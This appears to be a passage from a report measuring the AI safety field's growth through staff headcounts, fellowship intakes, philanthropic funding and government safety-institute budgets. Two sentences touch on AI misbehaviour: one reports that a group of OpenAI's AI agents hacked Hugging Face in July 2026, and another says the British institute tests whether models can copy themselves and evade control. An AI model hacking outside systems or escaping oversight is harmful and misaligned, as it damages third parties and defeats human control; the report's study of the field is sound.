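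Outside funding also can't guarantee that a centre will last. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which did much to make AI risk an academic subject, closed in 2024. By the institute's own account, the philosophy faculty had stopped it from raising funds or hiring since 2020, the same year Oxford was first on Yampolskiy's list. Permanent teaching posts and required courses would be stronger evidence that universities have accepted AI safety, because departments would have to keep paying for them from their own budgets after the founders and donors had moved on.

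## Numbers of people and training programmes

Nobody keeps a register of people who work on AI safety, and most public headcounts are based on lists compiled by Stephen McAleese. In 2022 McAleese estimated that the field had 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the total at 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. Both counts are meant to cover AI safety in the narrow sense, and the 2022 count explicitly excludes work on bias and the safety of self-driving cars.

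For the 2025 count, McAleese used Google's Gemini to help find organisations, then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications and guessed how many people at each one worked on safety. An early version of the technical list has 70 entries. The largest are Britain's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs, Anthropic with 40, the testing organisation METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30. Apart Research is mistakenly listed twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, which McAleese promised to correct.

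McAleese then calculated a total for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted curves to the results. The number of technical staff fitted an exponential curve that grows by 21% a year, and the number of non-technical staff fitted a straight line. McAleese gives a growth rate of about 30% a year for non-technical staff, but a straight line adds the same number of people every year and so has no constant percentage rate.

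### Why the growth rates disagree

The two published totals imply much faster growth than the curve does. If a group grows from N₀ to N₁ people in three years, then

annual growth = (N₁ / N₀)^(1/3) − 1

Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, which is 26% a year. The whole field went from 400 to 1,100, which is 40%.

Most of the disagreement comes from how the 2025 analysis estimates earlier years. McAleese had no staff numbers for those years, so the analysis gives each organisation its present size in every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind is therefore counted as having 30 safety staff in 2010, when it was a new start-up. Two older institutes add ten each, so the series starts at 50 people. Growth from 50 to 620 (the 2025 total in that early version, which McAleese later revised to 604) averages 18% a year over fifteen years. Without DeepMind's 30, the series would start at 20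 and growth would average 26%. A reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, while the model had about 50. McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high.

The 2022 analysis assumed instead that organisations start small and add staff steadily, and its curve grew by 28% a year. Applying each assumption to the same 2025 list gives substantially different results. Forty of the list's 70 entries date from 2022 or earlier.

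| Technical staff | 2022 | 2025 | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's two published totals | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| 2025 list, each organisation always at its present size | about 400 | 620 | 15% |
| 2025 list, each organisation growing steadily from one person | about 160 | 620 | 57% |

The last two rows use the same data for 2025. Neither assumption is realistic, and the true rate probably lies in the very wide range between them.

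Comparing the two published totals avoids this problem but has others. The 2022 list had 20 technical organisations, but the 2025 list has twice as many that date from 2022 or earlier, so some of the apparent growth comes from a more thorough search. The 2022 total also included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees, mostly identified from their posts on an online forum. The 2025 total includes hardly any such people, which makes the growth look smaller.

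The non-technical figures are even less comparable. They rose from 100 to 500, or 71% a year, partly because McAleese counted broad organisations more generously. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, had 4 people in the corrected 2022 count and 25 in the 2025 count. Someone who works there said perhaps a quarter of the 25, or about six, did relevant work, and McAleese offered to lower the number.

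### People the lists miss

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted only people at safety organisations, which left out others working on safety. Many academics do safety research without calling it that, and the list omitted several Chinese groups that do. The researcher's own centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 on the list. McAleese accepted the main point and called the total a proxy. It excludes, for example, someone who splits the week evenly between new alignment methods and ordinary language-model research.

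The conference data suggest that this group is large, since most 2026 safety papers had no link to safety organisations. McAleese's list does include some university groups, but most of the people who wrote those papers are probably not on it. Their numbers would grow if safety were becoming a normal part of AI, so the headcount could miss that change almost entirely.

Readers also thought the company figures looked low. The list has only 15 technical FTEs for OpenAI, and one reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese had tried to count only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that these teams could have outgrown the estimates. The companies' totals could be several times higher if people who train commercial chatbots to follow instructions count as safety staff.

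Another reader noticed that the estimate for 2016 had gone from under 50 technical researchers in the old analysis to over 100 in the new one. If every new list finds people who had already been in the field for years, the latest list must be missing people too. The reader suggested an undercount of 50–100%, which would put the 2025 total at 1,650 to 2,200. McAleese replied that the new analysis included more organisations and modelled their past size differently. This weakens the case for that percentage, because the new model would have raised the 2016 figure even with an unchanged list, but it doesn't rebut the argument that the latest list is missing organisations.

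### Other headcounts

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, also estimated 400 people in early 2023. Its *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* gave a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000 and added about 800 people in complementary roles, a figure it described as highly uncertain.

Estimates for 2026 are higher and vaguer. In the spring, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for the field, put its size at a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. In October, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety, gave a figure of two to three thousand people working full time. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was confident that the number working on misalignment was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands, and said that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates but not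 published them.

These people know the field well, but none gives a list that others could check, and nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's count for 2026. The difference between 1,100 in 2025 and 2,000 to 3,000 in 2026 is therefore not a reliable measure of a year's growth. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* has a similar problem. It compares an early estimate of Todd's with McAleese's later one and reports growth of 3,000% between 2017 and 2025, from a few dozen people to over a thousand. The field certainly grew a great deal in those years, but the percentage depends on whether the two men counted the same kinds of people.

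### Intake of the training programmes

Figures for training programmes are more reliable than the headcounts because organisers know exactly how many people they admit. The shortest courses have grown most. BlueDot Impact had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and has taught more than 10,000 in total. Its courses take 25 to 40 hours, and the later totals include people who studied biosecurity or AI governance.

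Fellowships are much smaller and usually involve a research project under a mentor. MATS had supported 213 people in five programmes by April 2024, according to a conference page kept by Longterm Wiki. It had supported 446 by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme. MATS made about 120 offers for that summer. It has since moved from two cohorts a year to three (MATS, 2026), so it could soon train around 360 people a year. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowship in 2025.

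AI companies now run fellowships as well. *Anthropic fellows program 2026* reports that more than 40% of the first group of Anthropic's fellows took full-time jobs at the company. OpenAI launched a safety fellowship in April 2026, according to Trend Hunter's *OpenAI Launches Fellowships to Advance AI Safety Research*. These fellowships are a sign that AI safety is becoming mainstream, because companies rather than donors pay for them. But companies also use them to recruit, and fellows who join the company may later work on something other than safety.

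Demand for places has grown faster than supply. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage), according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers, a rate of 5.5%. Acceptance rates are a poor measure of how many people want to enter the field, though, because the same person may apply to several fellowships and be counted by each. Every programme could therefore have a low acceptance rate even if the pool of applicants is fairly small.

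A falling acceptance rate also doesn't prove that fellows are getting better. According to the discussion of MATS's rising bar, mentors' ratings have consistently increased. But MATS later found almost no change over four cohorts, with average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, though mentors may expect more as fellows improve. MATS also found that a coding test used in selection predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards, and that applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings. Many of the people MATS rejects would presumably have done about as well as those it accepts.

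### How many graduates stay

The usual figure is that 80% of fellows stay in AI safety. It rests on weak data. In a survey of its first four programmes, MATS found that 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, but only 72 people, or 46% of alumni, responded. That implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 were known to be in the field:

lowest possible share = 56 / 157 ≈ 36%

highest possible share = (56 + 85) / 157 ≈ 90%

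The lower figure assumes that none of the 85 people who didn't respond had stayed, and the higher figure assumes that all of them had. Both assumptions are unlikely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys, so the true share is probably below 78%. MATS warns that the 123 responses it collected in a later survey come disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni.

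The 78% who "stayed in the field" consists of 49% who had a job or internship and 29% who were doing independent research, which is often temporary and depends on grants. A stricter follow-up covered fellows who had continued for a few extra months in 2024. About five months after that extension, MATS found 61% working full time on AI safety and another 22% doing some safety work. These fellows had already been selected twice, so their rate should be higher than that of fellows in general.

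For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay avoided the problem of non-response by examining the profiles of 647 current fellows and alumni from nine programmes. Clay also found that about 80% were in AI safety, while about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Clay describes the results as preliminary because they relied on AI tools and quick personal judgements about what counts as safety work. A third of the people in the data came from MATS, so the agreement with MATS's own figure is weaker confirmation than an independent sample would give.

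BlueDot's figures show how a loose definition of a safety job raises the count. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people BlueDot had reached now have full-time AI safety roles, almost as many as McAleese found in the entire field. BlueDot also states on its website that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". A quarter of its 10,000 graduates is 2,500, roughly the size of the whole field by Erwan's estimate, so BlueDot must be using "impactful" for a much wider range of jobs. Some alumni probably also had safety jobs before they took a course. Even if only half of the 1,000 are in jobs that McAleese would count, his total is very likely too low.

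### More fellows than jobs

Kairos and Constellation expect about 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven other programmes to train 300 people for roles such as management and operations. If 80% of the research fellows stayed in the field, it would need many new jobs.

Some people do more than one fellowship. In Clay's data, 11% did another one afterwards. Taking off that proportion leaves roughly 1,800 to 2,200 different people, and 80% of them is 1,400 to 1,800. The number of openings in a year is approximately

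openings = N × (g + r)

where N is the number of people in the field, g is its growth rate and r is the fraction who leave and need replacing. The table assumes that 10% leave each year.

| People in the field | Openings if it grows 20% a year | Openings if it grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 330 | 550 |
| 3,000 | 900 | 1,500 |

The field has room for even the low end of 1,400 to 1,800 only under the highest assumptions about its size and growth, and fellows would then have to take nearly every job, including the senior ones. So an 80% rate almost certainly can't hold for everyone who finishes a fellowship in 2026, even if it was right for the earlier, smaller programmes.

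Part of the explanation is probably that many of these fellows are not looking for a job yet. Twenty programmes would need an average of 100 to 125 fellows each to reach the total, and GovAI had only 74 in a record year. Some programmes must therefore be much larger, and these may well be part-time ones that people combine with a degree or another job. Kairos and Constellation also describe a typical route into research as four training programmes in a row before the first junior job, so repeat participation may be more common than Clay could see from the nine programmes in the data.

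John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. MATS concluded that organisations had more promising junior applicants than they could absorb, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few people. Several interviewees expected AI tools to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. Kairos and Constellation likewise report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often get five or fewer. They had a reason to stress this contrast, since they were announcing a programme to train people for those other roles, but the MATS interviews also support it, even though MATS mainly trains researchers.

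Growth in the number of fellows is good evidence of interest and of money for training, but much weaker evidence that the workforce is growing at the same pace. Including fellows can also distort headcount estimates. If all 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows worked full time for three months, they would add 500 to 625 FTEs, or about half of McAleese's 2025 total. Estimators usually don't say whether they chose to include trainees.

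### What a headcount can support

All recent estimates of the number of people working mainly on AI safety in the narrow sense fall between about 1,000 and 3,000 for 2025–2026. The lower end is close to a count of people at known safety organisations, and the upper end allows for people missing from that count. Including academics and company engineers whose work fits the broad sense would require a different method and give a much larger number.

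It is clearer that the field has grown than by how much. Thirty of the 70 entries on McAleese's technical list date from 2023 or later, and together they have about 240 FTEs, more than a third of the total. Those posts did not exist in 2022, however large the older organisations were then, and only three organisations on the list had closed. Some of the staff will have moved from older institutes, but there is no sign of a matching decline there.

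Measuring the growth rate precisely would require counting the same organisations in two different years by the same rules, perhaps from archived copies of their staff pages. Until someone does that, 21%, 26% and 40% a year are all defensible readings of McAleese's work. That range is too wide to confirm or refute 80,000 Hours' belief that the AI industry's staff is growing faster than the safety field's, which would mean that safety's share of AI staff is shrinking.

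## Philanthropic funding

A few very rich people supply much of the money behind safety organisations and their training programmes. Their giving has grown faster than any count of the people in the field, but most estimates of that giving from different years include different things.

### Early estimates

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, which is AI safety in the narrow sense. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did nearly all the work and together spent $1.75 million. Spending across the field rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The forecast for 2017 was $10.5 million, though some later summaries give $9 million.

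These figures include the cost of safety researchers at companies, guessed at $300,000 each. The Centre for Effective Altruism warned that this could exaggerate growth, because a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much without necessarily achieving more. It also tried to count money in the year organisations spent it. For example, it assumed that researchers with 2015 grants from the Future of Life Institute spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

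The next estimate, $40 million for 2019, comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). It covers only donors who identify with effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited time and money. Most of the data came from Open Philanthropy's grants, averaged over 2017–2019 because the funder often paid for three or more years at once. 80,000 Hours then guessed that other donors interested in the long-term future and in building the movement gave $30 million a year, and assigned part of that to AI. The estimate excludes company spending, so it isn't directly comparable with the $6.56 million estimate for 2016.

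McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* used the grant databases of the main funds. It lists about $80 million for 2023, with about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). For 2024 it lists $81 million, with $63.6 million, $13.2 million and $4 million from the same three funders respectively. McAleese also estimated that other sources added about $65 million in 2023. Half of that was the cost of companies' own safety teams, and $20 million was for two new grant programmes that companies had announced late in the year. The estimate for universities was especially uncertain, ranging from $220,000 to $64 million depending on how much ordinary academic research is counted.

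### The totals for 2025 and 2026

The fullest recent list is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund runs an online platform where donors fund safety projects, and compiled the list mainly for people looking for grants. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Description | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Largest funder, paid mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
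| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in Britain and Sweden | – | 100 |
| SFF | Grant rounds started by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Joint grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | 0 | 45 |
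| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent grants | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | – | 10 |
| Manifund | Online funding platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the LTFF | 1.2 | 4 |
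| **Total** | | **566.2** | **1,852** |

The working, leaving out zeros and blanks, is:

2025: 409 + 60 + 30 + 35 + 15 + 10 + 6 + 1.2 = 566.2

2026: 1,000 + 250 + 200 + 100 + 100 + 64 + 45 + 40 + 20 + 11 + 10 + 8 + 4 = 1,852

On these numbers, philanthropic funding more than tripled in a year, but the 2025 total is slightly too low. The table omits $7.08 million that the Future of Life Institute gave that year. Astralis also deployed over $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it presumably in 2025.

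Funding did not rise sevenfold in one year, as comparing $566 million with McAleese's $81 million for 2024 would suggest. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training, events and other support for the field). McAleese's overview lists less than 40% of that amount for Coefficient Giving. SFF's own chart shows $41 million for 2024, three times McAleese's figure for SFF. McAleese relied on public records and a narrow definition, and probably missed grants that funders published late or filed under another heading.

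Tracking the same four funders for three years gives a better estimate of the growth rate. The figures in the next table are in millions of dollars. Coefficient's come from Coefficient itself, and the others come from Manifund.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | under 30 | 60 | 200 |
| SFF | 41 | 35 | 64 |
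| LTFF and its successor | 5–6 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | about 245 | about 447 | about 1,270 |

Their giving grew about 1.8-fold in 2025 and should grow about 2.8-fold in 2026. Coefficient is responsible for most of both increases.

### How solid the 2026 total is

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is more than half the total. The figure is a sound estimate of its commitments to AI, although Manifund describes it as money for catastrophic risks, which would also cover pandemics. Coefficient reports that it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI alone, and it counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far this year. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, likewise expected Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, to make about $1 billion in AI grants during 2026.

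It is a poor estimate of what grantees will spend in 2026. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If both spend evenly, the first year's share is

70/2 + 68/3 ≈ $58 million

or about 40% of the $138 million that counts towards Coefficient's total. Much of the 2026 money will pay for work in 2027 and 2028.

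The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is much less certain. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising over $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", and Manifund assumed more would follow. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients. AI resilience also includes cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and defences against biological attacks, so some of the money may go to work that few people would call AI safety.

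Longview's $200 million figure comes from a recruitment page that it has since removed. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected $350 million by doubling the half-year increase in cumulative giving shown on Longview's website, from $89 million to $266 million. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit for all its causes, which include animal welfare.

Some money also appears twice in the table. The LTFF is putting about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, which has its own row. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, and Coefficient helps fund BlueDot, which expects to give away $11 million. Even if all of BlueDot's grants came from Coefficient, these overlaps would total about $16 million, or less than 1% of the total. Larger overlaps could exist among donors who take advice from both Longview and Coefficient, but neither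 publishes enough to show whether they do.

A cautious total would include only the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million, hold Longview at its 2025 level and remove the known overlaps:

1,852 − 120 − 140 − 16 = $1,576 million

That is still nearly three times the 2025 total. The large increase survives these corrections because it rests mainly on Coefficient.

### Promised, recorded and paid

For 2026, Manifund found $240.6 million in the public list of Coefficient's main AI fund and $46.3 million in the list of a wider fund for catastrophic risks. These database entries total $287 million, 30% less than the $409 million for 2025, even though Coefficient, the largest funder of AI safety, was committing far more than before. It committed $352 million in August alone, which is more than the database shows for the whole year.

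Some of the missing grants are public elsewhere, including $160 million for Resolution (a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving), the $70 million for Redwood and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding these brings the 2026 total to about $527 million. The remainder is grants that Coefficient has not yet listed or still expected to make. Totals for earlier years also change. Over two weeks in September, the wider fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff redated or reclassified some grants.

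The gap between commitments and payments is wider at the OpenAI Foundation. Across all its causes, it had announced $815 million in commitments by late September and approved over $750 million in grant agreements, but had paid out a little under $200 million. Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years, or roughly €7 million to €17 million a year.

Donors don't always pay what they promise. In December 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* gave cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund as an example of a new donor making larger grants. The fund at one point announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found that this money seemed not to have materialised. The FTX Future Fund granted about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, according to McAleese's overview. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind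 it, went bankrupt that November, and recipients had to return many of the later grants.

Commitments are a good guide to what donors intend and whether organisations can afford to hire. Payments are better for comparison with staff or paper counts from the same year, but few funders publish them by year.

### Dependence on one donor

Coefficient gave $409 million of the $566.2 million in donations listed for 2025, or 72%. Replacing the $409 million with Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, which also lowers the total, gives 69%. Manifund's database of individual grants includes more than 800 funders, but most are very small compared with Coefficient.

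Coefficient's expected share for 2026 is lower, at 54%. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for nearly half of the decline, and excluding the foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62%. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient also reports more than doubling the funding it directed from donors other than Good Ventures.

Because so much of the money comes from Coefficient, the field's income depends on how that one organisation works. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient grant staff on AI-focused teams, so $1 billion is about $23 million per person. Muehlhauser argues that a shortage of grantmakers is holding back spending, and that failing to hire one usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Coefficient has since sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it, and Coefficient approved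 Tsimerman's $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

A reader doubted that grantmakers could be the bottleneck, and named five established organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want to avoid relying on Coefficient and find other donors' money scarcer. He said others could use more money, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, or are waiting for its staff to reassess them. The first reason shows that an organisation can have a funding gap while its largest donor has money to spare, because taking more from that donor would make it more dependent.

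Funding rose quickly in 2026 partly because Coefficient Giving expects new philanthropists to arrive soon and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money. It is encouraging some grantees to plan bigger budgets now, including higher salaries and more computing power. For the same reason, Coefficient and Good Ventures promised $4.5 billion for 2026–2028 to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, mostly in global health (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Part of the growth in AI safety funding therefore comes from a donor who is speeding up giving in general. But AI's share has also grown. AI received about a tenth of effective altruist donations in 2019 and about a third of the money Coefficient directed in 2025.

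### The smaller funds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Outside recommenders assess the applicants, and the funder decides how much weight to give each recommender. The totals include some grants that other groups selected. SFF reports that its second round of 2023 came to $21.29 million, including $9.62 million recommended by Lightspeed Grants, another programme that Tallinn funded. Adding the two programmes' totals would count that $9.62 million twice and overstate funding for the field.

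Nearly all of SFF's increase in 2026 came from Moskovitz, who already finances most of Coefficient's work. He joined as a second funder and paid $29.03 million of that year's main round. Tallinn paid the other $34.10 million, almost exactly what SFF had recommended in 2025. SFF's recommenders can favour projects that Coefficient has turned down, but the recipients depend more on Moskovitz's fortune than the two separate rows in the table suggest.

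Not all of SFF's money goes to AI, either. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* used the websites of the 89 organisations SFF recommended that year to classify them, and put AI's share of the money at 86%. That would reduce the $35 million in the table to about $30 million.

The LTFF specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. It gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its departing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Of its remaining $3.7 million, about $2.8 million was for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund.

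BlueDot has more than replaced the LTFF in volume. By November it had made 1,181 quick grants averaging about $3,000 and 95 grants averaging about $59,000 for people changing careers. The LTFF raised about half of its money directly from individual donors in 2022, whereas BlueDot has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient and has taken over Coefficient's programme for career changers. Beginners looking for small grants can now apply for more money, but less of it comes from sources independent of Coefficient.

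### New donors and the mainstream

Schmidt Sciences is the only general science funder in Manifund's table, although mainstreaming should bring in such funders. It gave $10 million to 27 research projects in 2025, or 1.8% of that year's total, and is expected to give $20 million in 2026, which would be 1.1%. The 2026 estimate is uncertain because Schmidt has not yet announced the winners of three funding calls that closed between May and August.

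Schmidt Sciences also funds many other areas of science, so its grants are better evidence than Coefficient Giving's that AI safety is accepted as a field, but it provides only a tiny share of the field's philanthropic funding. The head of its safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and Schmidt's website lists no successor.

Astralis is the strongest sign that the donor base is widening. It pools money from well over a dozen donors in several countries, none of whom dominates, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It had raised more than $60 million by August and hoped to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. Beckers's fund is smaller, at perhaps $10 million a year, and supports individuals and young organisations. Astralis, Beckers and Schmidt together provide 7% of the 2026 total. They have brought new countries and decision-makers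 into the field, but Coefficient's expected increase for 2026 is more than four times their combined budgets.

Companies have contributed little through joint funds. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* in 2023 with help from Tallinn, Schmidt and two foundations. It started with just over $10 million, made two rounds of grants and is now winding down. Companies also help fund the British government's Alignment Project, and several give away computing power or run small grant programmes. Their largest contribution is probably the salaries of their own safety staff, which lists of donations don't include.

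A list like Manifund's is poorly suited to detecting whether AI safety has become a mainstream cause. It includes funders that call their work AI safety and that a safety researcher might apply to. A national science foundation that funds work on robustness, or a medical charity that funds studies of biased software, would not appear however much it spent. The list does show that organisations devoted to AI safety in the narrow sense still rely on donors who have cared about it for years. These organisations' rapid growth in 2026 shows that those donors are richer or more worried than before, but it is little evidence of whether the rest of philanthropy agrees with them.

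### Money from AI companies

Donations from AI fortunes could soon exceed all the funding described so far. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that new AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would be $2 billion a year, more than the table's total for 2026.

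Anthropic has since gone public. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. How much of this will reach safety organisations, and when, is unknown.

There is a good case for taking the money. It would let organisations rely less on Moskovitz, and many of the new donors would be employees who understand the technology. Companies that create a risk arguably ought to pay for reducing it. AI wealth also tends to grow when AI advances quickly, which is when safety research is most urgent. A commenter on Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, similarly suggested that a collapse in funding might matter less because money would be worth less if AI had stalled.

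The commenter's argument doesn't help much with planning, because share prices can fall while dangerous models remain in use, either because investors overpaid or because a rival has pulled ahead. Chen, who founded Manifund, asked how likely leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One respondent passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen also suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes already depend heavily on AI. If so, hundreds of new donors with Anthropic shares would spread funding decisions among more people but leave safety organisations exposed to the same fall in prices. The collapse of FTX did comparatively little damage because other donors' money did not depend on it.

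Conflicts of interest are a separate problem. An investigator whose donors own shares in the company under investigation has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for leniency. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of its outside investigators. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, uses this case to argue that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' market value.

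To avoid a conflict of interest when they fund AI policy, Coefficient and Good Ventures by default give away any stake they acquire by investing in AI and biosecurity companies. The proceeds go to the Against Malaria Foundation. The rule does not cover any other AI shares in a donor's portfolio.

The source of money matters more for some kinds of work than for others. A mathematician who studies how neural networks represent information can take money from an Anthropic shareholder with little risk to the results. The risk is much greater for groups that audit companies, investigate accidents or propose laws, because their findings can directly reduce the value of a donor's shares. Receiving cash several years in advance protects these groups from a crash and makes it harder for a donor to punish an unwelcome finding, but they will eventually need to ask for more. Astralis refuses company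 money, which gives them an alternative, but its whole expected budget for 2026 is a tenth of Coefficient's.

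## Government funding and the budgets of safety institutes

Government funding for AI safety doesn't depend on a few private fortunes or on AI companies' share prices. The easiest part to measure goes to safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023.

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. It tests leading models before and after release, for example to see how much they help with cyberattacks or whether they can copy themselves and evade control. It also tests the protections companies add against misuse, does its own alignment research, advises ministers and gives grants to outside researchers. Most of this work is AI safety in the narrow sense, so the budget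 of such an institute is a cleaner measure of it than most paper counts.

### From request to spending

A programme can have several budget figures at once because public money passes through several stages. In the United States, the president first requests an amount. Congress may pass an authorisation, which sets up a programme and specifies how much it may receive, but only an appropriation provides the money. The agency then commits the money through contracts, grants and salaries, which is called obligating it, and finally pays the bills.

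The American safety institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2025) shows that after an appropriation becomes law, NIST drafts a spending plan, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress approves it. The 2026 fiscal year began in October 2025, but Congress did not settle NIST's appropriation until late January, and in March NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that it was still waiting for the executive branch to approve its plan.

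The choice of budget stage can completely change the apparent growth. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* and cover all of the agency's AI work, of which the safety institute is a small part.

| Fiscal year | Appropriated | Obligated |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 51.0 | 38.2 |
| 2026 | 56.0 | 70.0 (planned) |
| 2027 | 73.0 (requested) | 73.0 (planned) |

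The programme's appropriations grew 10% in 2026 and would grow 30% in 2027, while its obligations would grow 83% in 2026 and only 4% in 2027. NIST left about a quarter of its 2025 AI money uncommitted and carried it forward, which meant that much of the activity Congress paid for in 2025 was due to happen a year later.

In Britain, a spending review sets each department's limits for several years, and Parliament then approves the money each year. Ministers often announce the total for the whole period, which makes a British announcement look larger than a single-year American appropriation.

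### Britain

In 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute later that year. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reports funding of £66 million per financial year. The £100 million was a starting sum, not an annual budget, so the lower figure isn't a cut.

In the 2025 spending review, the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for the institute, according to Out-Law News. Highways Magazine reports that the review's £2 billion for AI runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the £240 million covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year, so the pledge mostly extends the existing budget. If it covers three years, the period for which the review set day-to-day spending, it comes to £80 million a year, about a fifth more than the existing budget.

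Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that on 24 October 2026 the government promised the institute a further, larger increase of £120 million. Reuters does not say how many years the money covers, and the growth rate depends on that. Spread over four years, it would raise the £66 million annual budget by 45%, to £96 million. Over three years, it would raise the budget by 61%, to £106 million. If the institute had to spend everything in one year, its budget would nearly triple to £186 million, but a period of several years seems much more likely.

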